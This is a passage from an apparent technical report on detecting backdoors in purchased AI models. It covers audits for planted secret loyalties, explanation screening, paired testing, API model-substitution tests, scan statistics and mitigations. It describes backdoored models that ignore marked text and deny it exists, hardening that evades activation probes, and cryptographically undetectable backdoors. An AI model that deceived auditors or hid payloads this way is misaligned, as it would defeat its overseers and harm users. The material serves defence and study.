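Tarn can't run most of the checks described so far on its letter-writing model because the provider doesn't share the model's files. BAIT and ICLScan don't need the weights, but BAIT looks for a payload with fixed wording and ICLScan needs a suspected payload to copy. Neither is suited to finding a backdoor that makes a refund £20 too low.

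*What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026) shows how much an outside tester depends on knowing the trigger. The backdoored models ignore any text between two special marks, leaving it out of summaries and denying that it exists. On documents without the marks, they behave almost exactly like the originals, so monitoring their outputs doesn't reveal the backdoor. A tester who knows the marks can put a fact between them and ask about it. The original version of the largest model, with 120 billion parameters, answered all eight such questions correctly, and the backdoored version answered none.

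Tarn doesn't know the trigger, if there is one, but it can still probe for a behaviour it fears, compare how the model answers nearly identical requests, and check that the provider is still serving the model Tarn tested.

### Looking for a secret loyalty

A monitor caught some of the training data behind the secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted, but auditors had much more trouble finding the loyalty in the finished models, which were Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. At each size, the model encouraged extreme action in about 70% of test conversations where the user held extreme views that favoured the chosen politician. It did so in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

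The auditors tried five techniques, each with ten prompts that they ran three times:

- asking the model directly about its loyalties
- writing the start of the model's answer and letting it continue
- writing the start of a private "scratchpad" in which the model plans its answer
- having the model continue plain text, without the usual chat layout
- letting the model write the user's messages as well as its own

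A chat API may allow only the first of these, since the others need control over text that the provider normally adds itself.

Lamerton and Roger also varied what the auditors knew in advance. The table gives the best result any technique achieved on any of the three models.

| What the auditor knew | Best detection rate |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
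| The same, plus the kind of user who sets off the loyalty | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties, plus the politician's name | 17% |

The 17% is five answers out of 30 and came from directly questioning the 7-billion-parameter model. On models trained with more diluted poison, no technique succeeded more than once in 30 tries. Knowing what kind of user to imitate didn't help the auditors, but knowing who stood to gain helped a little. An assessor should therefore start by listing people and companies that might benefit.

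Lamerton and Roger then used Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI agent holds whole conversations with a model and other models score the transcripts. They ran 20 audits of each model at each level of information given to the agent. Unless the agent was told both the politician and the kind of user, loyal models scored largely the same as untrained ones. When it was told both, human readers saw the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations. However, the readers also saw loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations with the smallest model before it was trained to be loyal. Extreme prompts can get extreme answers from an ordinary model, so the transcripts alone don't show that somebody planted a loyalty.

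A better test is to repeat the audit with other names. When Lamerton and Roger substituted four other politicians, the actual beneficiary scored higher on three of Petri's four measures. In a similar comparison using the five fixed techniques, the behaviour appeared in 18% of answers for the actual beneficiary and 4% to 8% for the others. An auditor who has guessed the beneficiary and the situation can therefore check the guess fairly well.

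Testing is difficult because there are so many possible guesses. If Tarn lists 12 possible beneficiaries and 10 situations, and holds 20 conversations for each combination, it needs 2,400 conversations, which a company could afford. An auditor with no idea what to look for might list 1,000 of each and would need 20 million conversations.

These results may make black-box auditing look worse than it is. The loyalty appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the original tests, which may be partly why the auditors missed it. Tarn's scenario should also be easier to test, like the flattery in AuditBench. Customers often ask to cancel, so a few hundred test letters would trigger the payload many times, and Tarn can calculate the correct refund for each one.

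### Asking for an explanation with every answer

An assessor can also screen individual answers while the model is in use. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, tested this on language models that sort text into categories. They asked each model for a category and a short explanation, then measured how much of the explanation came from the input:

> D = 1 − max(word overlap, similarity to the closest clause)

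Word overlap is the share of the explanation's meaningful words that also occur in the input. Suppose a customer writes, "The courier lost my parcel." A normal classifier might label this a complaint and explain that the courier lost a parcel. If a trigger forces the label "praise", the model may explain that the customer is delighted with the service, although nothing in the message supports this. D is then high, so the system sends the answer to a person.

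Liu and Zou set the cut-off using 256 clean examples, with no information about the trigger. They tested two models with 7 billion parameters on five datasets and four kinds of attack. Before screening, the attacks succeeded at least 98.7% of the time. After screening, no more than 1.9% of triggered inputs got through in 37 of the 40 combinations, and the screen wrongly stopped at most 3.7% of clean inputs. The worst result was on news articles, where half of the triggered inputs from one kind of attack got past the screen with a Qwen model, compared with 1% with a Mistral model.

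These attackers had trained their models to give the wrong category but not to justify it. Liu and Zou trained Qwen models to give a convincing explanation as well. Even with a looser cut-off intended to stop 10% of clean inputs, 69% to 92% of the attacks got through.

A second stage then asks the model to quote its evidence. It gives the model the quotes alone, the text without the quotes, and separate parts of the text, and checks whether the category stays the same. Adding this stage reduced the share of attacks that got through to between 46% and 63%, but a screen that misses about half of the attacks can't protect an automated system. The second stage also relies on the suspect model to check its own evidence.

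Tarn can avoid that problem because ordinary software can calculate each refund from the customer's record and compare the result with the figure in the letter. The software would catch a refund that is £20 too low even if the model gave a reasonable explanation for it.

### Changing one detail at a time

In paired testing, an assessor gives the model the same task twice with one detail changed, such as the customer's name, the country, the date or the topic. If the detail shouldn't matter, the model should make mistakes equally often in both versions. The assessor doesn't need to know the exact trigger, but the test can reveal a backdoor only if one of the details activates it.

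The best-known example is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The company gave DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, 50 coding tasks. It wrote 121 versions of a short description of the customer and put them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. The model did each task five times with each version, for a total of 30,250 answers. Another language model then judged how secure the code was. It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also rated.

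When the prompt had no added description, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

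CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights instead of using DeepSeek's API, so that filters on DeepSeek's servers couldn't affect the answers. The method needs only the model's outputs, so Tarn could use it on a hosted model. But if Tarn found a difference, it couldn't tell whether the weights, a filter or hidden instructions caused it.

A difference of this kind can also have an innocent cause, and the first to rule out is chance. Each description received 250 answers. If we treat the answers as independent, the standard error of the 8.2-point gap is about 3.8 points, so the gap is only 2.2 standard errors. Among 120 comparisons, about six would pass the usual 5% test by chance, so the Tibet figure isn't convincing by itself. The broader pattern is better evidence. CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when the description mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, and a smaller model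 trained on R1's answers showed largely the same effects.

Even a real difference may be an unintended result of training. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately taught the model to write insecure code for these groups. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to comply may have given it negative associations with certain names, which could then affect its work on unrelated tasks. CrowdStrike didn't have the training data to test this possible explanation.

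A difference in error rates can also have more ordinary causes. Changing the country may introduce different laws or a different currency, which makes the task harder. The judge may react to names in the code, so it's best to remove them before judging. A customer in Tibet would get worse code whatever the cause, but an assessor needs more evidence than a difference in error rates to report a backdoor.

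For its own test, Tarn could write 400 pairs of requests with the same premium, dates and correct refund. In one version the customer is cancelling, and in the other Tarn is correcting an overpayment. Pairs in which both letters are right or both are wrong don't help to distinguish the versions. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the cancellation letter is wrong, and c the number in which only the other letter is wrong. If the reason for the refund makes no difference, b and c should be about equal, and their gap in standard errors is

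> z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If b is 18 and c is 4, z is about 3, and a gap this large would occur by chance in about one test in 230. But if Tarn tested 20 different details, it would have about an 8% chance of seeing at least one such gap by luck. It should therefore repeat the suspicious comparison with new pairs before accusing anyone. It should also check the direction of the errors, because a model that is bad at arithmetic should sometimes refund too much.

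### Checking which model is answering

All these tests assume that the model Tarn tested is the one that writes its letters. A provider can compress the model to save money, or send some requests to a cheaper one, without telling its customers.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test of whether answers from an API and answers from a trusted copy of the model could have come from the same source. The test compares answers to the same prompt position by position. If answers from the same source match each other more closely than answers from different sources do, the sources probably differ. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test typically detected compression or watermarking 77.4% of the time.

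In summer 2024, they then tested 31 endpoints (services that each offered a particular model) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's own weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A difference doesn't prove dishonesty, since a provider may have compressed the model openly or made a mistake in its settings.

Resellers are a bigger worry. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to well-known models without disclosing how they get it. The study found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time of writing.

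The researchers tested eight models through each of three resellers. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 failed an identity test that compares a model's answers to chosen questions with known models' answers. Another three matched the right model, but poorly. The models that two resellers offered as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers.

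Zhang and colleagues also tried the identity test on endpoints they had set up themselves. The test wrongly failed 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutions. The test from Gao and colleagues wrongly failed about 5% and missed 19%. Neither test can prove which model is running, and a reseller can change models after passing. If Tarn buys access through a reseller, that adds another party that could alter the model or the letters.

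A provider that replaces the model for only some requests is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this that needs a local copy of the claimed model. The local copy reads each answer from the API and calculates how surprising it is:

> z = sum of (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(sum of σₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t under the local copy, Hₜ is the average surprisal expected at that position, and σₜ² is the variance. An answer from the claimed model should usually have a z near 0. Honest providers use different settings, which can shift all the scores together, so the test first adjusts for any shift across the batch. It then counts the answers whose z is still above 3.

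The table shows how often the test detected substitutes for Qwen3.8-27B under ordinary user settings. The first three result columns are for 200 requests and the last is for 400.

| Substitute | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 10% replaced, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version, from another provider | 19% | 69% | 98% | 93% |
| Previous version, from the developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
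| Previous version's mixture-of-experts relative | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Smaller current model | 69% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On 26 endpoints that the researchers judged to be honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API fees. But as the second row shows, the test almost never detected the previous version when it came from the developer's own platform, and doubling the number of requests didn't help.

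A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* presents a method designed to avoid recognisable patterns. In *API-TAIL*'s comparison, this method never detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests once its cut-off allowed for the range of honest settings. Tarn can at least make its tests harder to recognise by using prompts that look like its ordinary letters and sending them from its ordinary account.

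Tarn's provider doesn't publish its weights, so Tarn can't run a trusted copy. If the API returns token probabilities, Tarn may still be able to learn about the model's origin. Kim and Lee, in *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, tested 182 model variants and found that one probability per token was enough to screen for descendants of a known model, but not to tell which descendant the provider was using. Tarn could use such a screen to decide which open-weight base to examine for backdoors.

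### Noticing when the model changes

Without a trusted copy, Tarn can compare the model's current behaviour with its past behaviour. This addresses Tarn's third threat scenario, in which a dishonest employee alters the hosted model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes three similar incidents in 2025, when the Grok chatbot on X ran with altered system prompts. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

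The simplest method is to send the same prompts at regular intervals and compare the answers. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests per check. In the paper's tests, it detected a new model family, a new version, compression and new serving software at the first check after each change. It took 18 checks to detect a small change to the temperature setting, which controls how random the answers are.

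Many of the changes a monitor finds will be harmless. One provider, Parasail, confirmed that it had switched to different hardware after a machine failed. At another, DeepInfra, nearly every check in November 2025 indicated a change, and Tarn would learn very little from an alarm on an endpoint that unstable.

Token probabilities make monitoring much cheaper because they can shift before the output text changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the possible first tokens of the reply. In tests on open-weight models, this revealed changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking every hour would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the test from Gao and colleagues. Chauvin's team followed 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, though they couldn't confirm the causes.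 Only 23% of the endpoints they reached on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned these probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model using prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. To find these prompts, the researchers send random short inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that get different replies. A tiny change in the weights can break such a tie, so the replies may change completely. Finding the prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the endpoints, and monitoring then cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

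Near-ties are useful because of the number of answers a tester needs. Suppose an outcome has probability p before a change and p′ afterwards. To have an 80% chance of noticing the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a tester needs about this many answers from each period:

> n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′)] / (p − p′)²

To detect a rise from 2% to 4% in the share of letters with a wrong refund, Tarn would need 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004, or about 1,140 letters from before the change and the same number from after it. For a near-tie prompt on which one of the two replies goes from 50% to 80%, the same formula gives 7.84 × 0.41 / 0.09, or about 36 answers from each period. Tarn could run this second test every day, but at the 5% level it would get about 18 false alarms a year, so it should use a stricter cut-off or require two alarms in a row.

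The cheap test shows only that something has changed. If it raises an alarm, Tarn should rerun its refund tests and paired comparisons, since the earlier results may no longer apply. Leshin and colleagues say the same about safety checks in general.

Change detection can't find a backdoor that was in the model when monitoring began, and it may miss a carefully made one added later. Small changes made with LoRA adapters were harder to detect with the probability method than ordinary fine-tuning was. An edit to a few neurons, like those made with Lazarus, might not affect a near-tie at all. A change to the system prompt that applies only to cancellations could leave the reply to "x" almost the same. Tarn should therefore include some cancellation requests among its regular probes, even though they need more answers.

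### What to ask the provider for

The provider can answer some of these questions far more easily than Tarn can, but it may not want to. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues contacted four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. Tarn should get the answers it needs, and write them into the contract, before it depends on the service.

| Ask for | What a useful answer includes |
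|---|---|
| A fixed version | A dated model name, with the compression, system prompt and filters also fixed |
| Notice of changes | Written notice before any of these change, and a period when both versions are available |
| The route | Whether the provider runs the model itself or passes requests to another company |
| Token probabilities | At least one per token of output |
| Poisoning checks | The version checked, the methods, who ran them and what they found |
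| Control over changes | Who can alter the weights or system prompt, and who has to approve it |
| Right of audit | Access to change records, and permission for an independent assessor to test the weights |

A fixed version needs a precise definition, because a provider might compress the weights or change the instructions under the same model name and still consider the version unchanged. The overlap between versions matters because it lets Tarn test the new model while the old one continues to write letters.

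"We scan for backdoors" is too vague an answer to the question about poisoning checks. Tarn should ask whether the provider scanned the finished model or only the training data, and whether it repeated the scan after compression. It should also ask how many deliberately backdoored models the scan detected and how many clean ones it wrongly flagged. If the provider built on someone else's model, Tarn needs to know whether anyone checked that base model.

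A provider that won't hand over its weights may still let an assessor examine them on the provider's premises. The contract should then say which tests the assessor may run, because a right to read policies and certificates wouldn't allow a weight comparison or a trigger search. It should also let the assessor confirm that the weights it examines are the ones used to answer Tarn's requests. A hash can link the examined files to the provider's release records, but linking them to the running service would require something stronger, such as the trusted execution environments that Zhang and colleagues mention, which use special hardware to verify a model's integrity.

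## What a clean result or an alarm is worth

Suppose Tarn has the hosted model draft 3,000 test letters, checks every refund and finds no errors. This limits how often the model can be making such errors, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the model gets a share p of refunds wrong, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a spotless result is

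> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 letters, Tarn can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%. If it sends 200,000 such letters a year, that still allows up to 200 wrong refunds.

The tests have to be independent. If Tarn writes 100 requests and runs each one 30 times, it gets 3,000 letters but only 100 chances to include a trigger, so the bound on the share of requests that contain one is 3%, not 0.1%.

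The bound also applies only to inputs like those tested, and an attacker can choose a trigger that none of them contain. If an accomplice puts an agreed phrase in every cancellation request, the payload may appear in all of the accomplice's letters, even though the 0.1% bound still holds for everyone else's.

### From a scan result to a probability

The same arithmetic applies to tests of a scanner. The Microsoft scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues caught 36 of 41 fixed-payload backdoors (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With n = 13, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 21% on the false-alarm rate, so the scanner could wrongly flag about one clean model in five.

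To turn a scan result into a probability, an assessor also needs a prior, which is the chance of a backdoor before the scan. Let π be the prior, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule then gives

> P(backdoor, given an alarm) = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]
>
> P(backdoor, given a clean scan) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Nobody knows what fraction of models like Tarn's coding agent have a backdoor. The table assumes 1 in 100 and shows what would happen if someone scanned 10,000 such models.

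| | If f is 0 | If f is 21% |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models flagged | 88 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Clean models flagged | 0 of 9,900 | About 2,040 of 9,900 |
| Chance of a backdoor after an alarm | 100% | 4% |
| Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan | 0.12% | 0.15% |

The value of an alarm depends almost entirely on the scanner's false-alarm rate, f, which hardly affects the value of a clean scan. Even at f = 1%, an alarm would mean only a 47% chance of a backdoor. To show that f is below 1%, the scanner's developers would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

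The chance of a backdoor after a clean scan also depends on the prior. If Tarn had found a suspicious chat template in the same download and put the chance of a backdoor at 50%, a clean scan would reduce it only to 11%.

The detection rate is also uncertain, because with only 41 models, sampling error alone allows a true rate from about 74% to 95%. All 41 models had the same trigger and payload, so the result is closer to repeated tests of one attack than to tests of 41 different attacks.

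Tarn can learn more from an alarm by testing the string the scanner recovered. If the string makes the checkpoint give the same strange answer to many new prompts, and has no such effect on the declared base model, the chance of a backdoor is far higher than 4%.

A model can have a working trigger that no attacker planted. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes "natural trojans", weaknesses that models develop by learning false shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker who discovers one can exploit it like a planted backdoor. Tarn should therefore treat a working trigger as a defect, whatever its cause, but needs other evidence before accusing the supplier.

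### Backdoors the scanner doesn't cover

The figure of 0.12% assumes that any backdoor in Tarn's model is of the kind used to test the scanner. Let c be the chance that a backdoor, if there is one, is of that kind. If the scanner has no chance of catching other kinds, its overall detection rate is c × 87.8%. Starting from a prior of 1% and assuming no false alarms, a clean scan leaves these probabilities:

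| Chance that the scanner covers the backdoor, c | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 0.56% |
| 20% | 0.83% |
| 0% | 1.00% |

In the last row, Tarn has learned nothing from the scan. This could realistically happen, because the scanner's paper is public and an attacker can read which triggers the scanner was built to find. Using a context trigger with a payload of slightly bad advice takes the attacker more effort, but it makes a clean scan nearly worthless.

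Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no detector can work against every possible attacker, except when the data can take very few values. A detector therefore has to rely on some assumption about what the attacker did. The theorem doesn't rule out detectors that work well when their assumptions hold, so an assessor should write those assumptions next to every clean result.

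### Several scans with the same blind spot

Running more scans helps less than it seems to. Suppose 30% of plausible backdoors are of kinds that none of Tarn's scanners cover, and each scanner independently misses 12% of the rest. The chance that all k scanners miss a backdoor is

> 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.12ᵏ

One scanner misses 38% of backdoors, two together miss 31%, and five together miss 30%. If Tarn treated the five scans as fully independent, it would calculate a combined miss rate of less than 1% (0.38⁵).

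Some of the methods Tarn might use share blind spots. Subtracting weights and imitating activations depend on a clean base model, while BAIT and the Microsoft scanner work best on payloads with fixed wording. Tarn would get more from one method of each type, plus tests in copies of its working environment, than from four scanners that look for repeated text.

In the *TrojAI* report's data from nine rounds of a detection contest, the average correlation between two detectors' scores was between 0.68 and 0.87, depending on the round and the set of models. Some of that correlation comes from accuracy, since two accurate detectors will both give high scores to backdoored models. But the report warns that combining detectors that make similar mistakes can reinforce their errors.

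The contest's organisers tried two ways of combining the best detectors. On models the contestants had never had access to, at least one combination beat the best single detector in five of the nine rounds. In two other rounds, one combination scored slightly worse than it would have by answering "50%" for every model.

Combining detectors from different teams gave better results. The organisers measured this with cross-entropy loss, a score that penalises confident mistakes, so lower is better. In a round on image classifiers, five detectors from three teams had a combined loss of 0.149, compared with 0.233 for the best combination from a single team. Using all 17 eligible detectors lowered the loss only slightly, to 0.148.

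### A ladder of access

More access to a model should reveal more backdoors, and Russinovich measured how much more for one family of attacks. The backdoored models ignore any text between two special marks. In a code-review assistant, the backdoor's harmful output could be a clean review of weak code. An unmodified 80-billion-parameter coding model flagged the weaknesses planted in all 18 test files, but its backdoored version flagged them in only 8 when the weak code was between the marks.

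Russinovich made two simple versions of the backdoor and a hardened one, whose training also teaches the model to give little attention to the marked text. The table lists the results of different checks, ordered by the access they need.

| What the assessor examines | Result |
|---|---|
| Outputs, without knowing the marks | No sign of the hardened backdoor |
| Outputs, knowing the marks | A few questions about marked text reveal it |
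| Activations in the last layer | A probe recovered the hidden content 57% and 79% of the time in the simple versions, but only 2% to 5% in the hardened ones |
| Activations in every layer | A faint trace in early layers of some hardened models, with up to 22% recovery |
| Attention to the marked text | Abnormally low in all six hardened models |

Hardening almost completely hid the content from the last-layer probe, which would be right 2.5% of the time by guessing. But it left another sign, unusually low attention from later text to the marked passage. Russinovich divided this attention by the attention to an equally long passage just before it. The ratio was between 0.76 and 1.97 in the unmodified models, and between 0.0002 and 0.43 in the hardened ones. When Russinovich removed the attention penalty from training, the ratio returned to normal, but the probe recovered the hidden content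 perfectly.

The attacker would like to avoid both signs at once, but three attempts to do so failed. In one, the model kept a normal attention ratio of 1.20 but went back to reading the marked text and answered 97% of questions about it correctly, so the backdoor was no longer useful. Russinovich doesn't claim that every such attempt must fail.

The checks on activations and attention require a suspected trigger. When the true pair of marks was among 192 candidate pairs, the attention ratio ranked it first for every backdoored model tested, but a search that started without the true pair never found it. The weights were therefore very useful for confirming a suspected trigger but much less useful for finding an unknown one.

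### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no practical test can exist for some models, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers assume. Better tests might still prevent the failures described above.

They consider a customer who pays someone else to train a classifier. Suppose Tarn hired a contractor to train its claims model. The contractor could make the model reverse its decision whenever a claim contains a valid digital signature, hidden in small details such as the last digits of an amount. Only the contractor has the private key for making valid signatures, so nobody else can find a claim on which the backdoored model's decision differs from that of a model without the backdoor. Even someone who had seen several claims with valid signatures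 couldn't make a new one.

This construction works for any classifier, but it only defeats an assessor who is limited to inputs and outputs. Someone who inspected the weights could see the part that checks signatures.

A second construction also withstands full inspection of the weights and training data. It applies to simple networks whose first-layer weights are random numbers that training doesn't change. An honest trainer draws each neuron's weights g from a standard normal distribution, whereas the attacker makes them vary slightly more in one secret direction ν:

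> honest: g ~ N(0, I)
>
> backdoored: g ~ N(0, I + θνν′)

Here I is the identity matrix, θ sets the amount of extra variation, and νν′ confines that variation to the direction ν. Adding a small multiple of ν to an input shifts many neurons at once and can change the model's decision. To detect the backdoor, an assessor would have to tell the two distributions apart without knowing ν. This is a version of sparse principal component analysis, a problem the proof assumes no efficient algorithm can solve.

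The proof for the full-access case covers only two kinds of simple network, neither of them a language model. It also assumes that the assessor has no clean original to compare with. If Tarn has the base developer's own files, it can still subtract one set of weights from the other and see whether somebody changed them.

Researchers have since extended the idea to other networks. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, describe one that even unlimited computing power couldn't reliably detect. The attacker has a secret vector z that can be added to any input x with almost no effect on the output:

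> M(x + z) ≈ M(x)

With such a vector, an attacker could make two very different inputs look the same to the model. An assessor with unlimited computing power could find a vector like z, but that would not show that the model was backdoored, because honestly trained models of this type contain such vectors too. The attacker's advantage is that they already know one and don't have to search for it.

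The theorem covers networks with many layers if the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, the later layers do not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. The backdoored and honest models then differ statistically by about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Bogdanov and colleagues also criticise one of the 2022 constructions because someone without its key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides.

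For ordinary image classifiers the evidence is weaker. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, planted backdoors in two widely used designs, and none of five standard defences removed them without ruining the model. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the backdoors are undetectable. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) attempts such a proof for image classifiers that have already been trained. Eggen and colleagues object that it compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original with random noise added, rather than with the original itself.

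The closest result for language models is about finding the trigger, which is a separate problem from noticing the backdoor. In *Unelicitable backdoors via cryptographic transformer circuits* (2024), Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. No efficient search can find an input that activates the backdoor, even with full access to the weights.

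For example, a model can store only the hash of its trigger, which an assessor can read but can't use to work out the trigger. Eggen and colleagues note that the construction isn't fully undetectable, so an assessor might still notice unusual structure in the weights. Tarn shouldn't assume that a failed trigger search rules out a backdoor, especially if the weight comparison found changes that nobody can explain.

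### What the theorems leave open

Most backdoors in this report come from poisoned training data, and a recent result suggests that attackers can't give those the same cryptographic protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) starts from the fact that a poisoned model has to learn its trigger condition from labelled examples. If the condition is too hard to learn, the attack fails. If the attacker's training procedure can learn it from 10,000 examples, a defender with 10,000 similar examples can run the same procedure and learn it too.

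Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers. In one test, the trigger was a high number at one secret position. The attackers' models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. In the other test, the trigger depended on a secret calculation involving all 16 numbers. Both sets of models scored about 50%, the same as guessing.

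The defender needs representative examples of the trigger, which an assessor usually lacks. The result would be more useful to Tarn after a fraud. If investigators had collected false claims that the model approved, they could train a second model to recognise what those claims had in common.

Kaneko also tried to get the examples with an older trigger-search method. The search was given the payload, and it worked for triggers that required up to eight strings to appear together but mostly failed at ten. The theorem doesn't cover edits made directly to the weights, such as those in the Lazarus attack.

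A defender can also check individual inputs while the model is in use, without deciding whether the whole model is backdoored. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analyse this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker starts with an honest function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and must change the function's answer on that trigger while changing it on at most a share ε of all inputs. The defender then receives either the honest function with an ordinary input or the changed function with the trigger, and has to say which.

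The defender can query the function on a small random sample of other inputs, predict the answer to the suspicious input from the results, and compare that prediction with the actual answer. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote makes the prediction more reliable. With unlimited computing power, the defence works when ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d measures how complex the possible functions are. A rare trigger helps this defender because the backdoor leaves nearly all the sampled answers unchanged.

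With realistic computing power, the defence works for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Under cryptographic assumptions, it can fail for general computer circuits of practical size. Assuming a random trigger also favours the defender, since real attackers choose their own. Christiano and colleagues show that if the attacker could choose the trigger freely, an undetectable backdoor would be too easy to make.

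Users can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. In one of their examples, a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers to 15% of sums. To calculate 17 + 25, the user picks a random number, say 6, and asks the program for 17 + 6, then 25 − 6, then the sum of the two answers. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result gives 42 with high probability, even if someone has corrupted the answer to 17 + 25.

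The method works because addition lets the user replace one question with several random ones. The 2024 paper proves similar results for tasks whose correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or a simple set of yes-or-no rules. An insurance premium might nearly follow such a formula. The proofs don't extend to writing login code, so Tarn can't use this method to clean its coding agent.

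## Deciding whether to accept, restrict, repair or reject

Tarn has to decide what to do with its three purchases without proof that any of them is clean. It can accept a model for the planned use, restrict what the model can do, try to repair the weights, or reject the model and use something else.

### Starting with the damage

The chance of a backdoor is the hardest number to estimate, so it helps to have a rule that doesn't depend on it. The assessor assumes that the model has a backdoor, that the trigger will appear, and that the payload is the worst one the model's permissions allow. Then:

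1. If a check found a trigger that works on this model but not on its base, or a large change to the weights that nobody can explain, reject the model.
2. If Tarn could afford the worst payload, accept the model.
3. If it couldn't, take away permissions until it could.
4. If the model can't do its job with the permissions that remain, replace it.

Under this rule, a clean scan never justifies giving a model more permissions. It does support accepting the model when the potential damage is serious but tolerable, provided the scan covers the payload Tarn is worried about.

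| Choice | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Few permissions, known origin, clean results from relevant checks | A payload could do damage that Tarn can't reverse |
| Restrict | Nothing found, but a payload could do serious damage | The job itself needs the dangerous permission |
| Repair | Tarn has the weights, knows which payload it fears and has no good substitute | API-only access, or no idea what the payload might be |
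| Reject | A working trigger, unexplained changes, or a substitute that costs little more | The substitute comes from a supplier Tarn knows even less about |

### Restricting what the model can do

Restricting a model's access limits what a backdoor can do, even if nobody has found the backdoor. A backdoor changes the model's output, but other software controls what happens to that output. For example, a coding agent on a machine with no route to the customer database can't copy the database, whether the trigger is a date, a phrase or a situation. The security company LevelBlue's blog post *why principle of least privilege matters more than ever* compares a backdoored model with access to tools to a malicious insider, since the model can act only within the privileges it runs with.

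Microsoft's November 2026 guidance, as Pogorelec reports it, recommends four limits for agents. The first is least privilege, or giving an agent only the permissions it needs. Tarn's agent needs to edit code, but it doesn't need the keys to release it. In one of Microsoft's examples, a change of date activates a backdoor during a routine task, and the agent runs the attacker's code with whatever permissions it already has.

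Microsoft also recommends running the agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a temporary virtual machine. If the sandbox holds only the files for one task and Tarn deletes it afterwards, a destructive command can damage little beyond those files.

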